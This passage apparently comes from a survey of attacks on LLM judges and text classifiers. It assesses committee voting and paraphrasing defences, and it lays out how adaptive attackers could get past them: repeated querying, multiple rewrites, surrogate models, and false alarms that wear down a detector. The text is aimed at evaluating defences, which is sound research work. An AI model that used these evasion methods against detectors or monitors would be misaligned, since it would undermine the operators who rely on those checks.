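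These are ordinary mistakes, made without an attacker. An edit tuned to a quirk of one model should transfer less to other models, and voting should help more against it. Voting may not help at all against a good planted note. A committee of GPT-6 Luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash would have been wrong every time on Yao and colleagues' note that claimed certainty.

Maloyan and Namiot report much better results for voting as a defence. Their strongest attack succeeded 43% to 74% of the time against single models, 26.8% against a mixed committee of five models and 19.3% against a committee of seven. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls committees the strongest mitigation in Maloyan and Namiot's study.

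The figures are inconsistent, however. Maloyan and Namiot list only five models, so it isn't clear which models made up the committee of seven. The single-model rates for those five add up to 2.93, so a text would fool 2.93 of them on average. Even with the overlap in errors most favourable to the committee, at least 31% of the texts would fool three or more members. The committee's lower rate suggests that it was tested on weaker texts, perhaps built for one member and then tried on the rest. An attacker who can query the committee could instead keep searching until a majority gives the wrong answer.

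### Attackers who know about the defence

None of the tests of reminders, paraphrasing, simplification or label disguise included an attacker who adapted to the defence. Sultana and colleagues, for example, took finished rewrites and checked how many still fooled the classifier after being paraphrased. A spammer testing messages on the live filter would see labels that already reflected the paraphrase, and could keep trying until a message got through, even without knowing that the filter paraphrases anything.

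An attacker could get past a paraphrasing defence with a few extra tries. Paraphrasing restored the correct label for 22% of Dynamic Deceptor's SMS rewrites. If a spammer prepared two rewrites of each message that both fooled the undefended model, and paraphrasing worked on each independently, it would restore the correct label for both only about 5% of the time. An attacker with a surrogate model could adapt to the defence without querying the target, by paraphrasing each candidate privately and submitting one that still fools the surrogate.

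Defences usually look weaker against attackers who adapt to them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) changed existing image attacks to avoid sending queries that were too similar, and found four query-monitoring systems highly vulnerable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each.

Adaptive tests of text classifiers are still uncommon. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tested a classifier trained to detect planted instructions in the text AI agents read. On one benchmark, an agent carried out the planted instruction in 0.0% of fixed attacks and 8.0% of adaptive attacks. A defence can therefore stay largely effective under adaptive attack, but testing this one only with fixed attacks would have suggested complete protection.

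An attacker can also target the detector. In *RedHerring Attack* (2025), the altered text triggers the detector, but the classifier still labels it correctly. A human moderator then has to check the false alarm, and after enough false alarms an operator could decide to switch the detector off.

Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers also needs to be tested against attacks. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers usually evaluate this safeguard on unattacked inputs. An attacker who keeps editing a text until the model is confident in the wrong label, as Formento and colleagues did, would avoid review.
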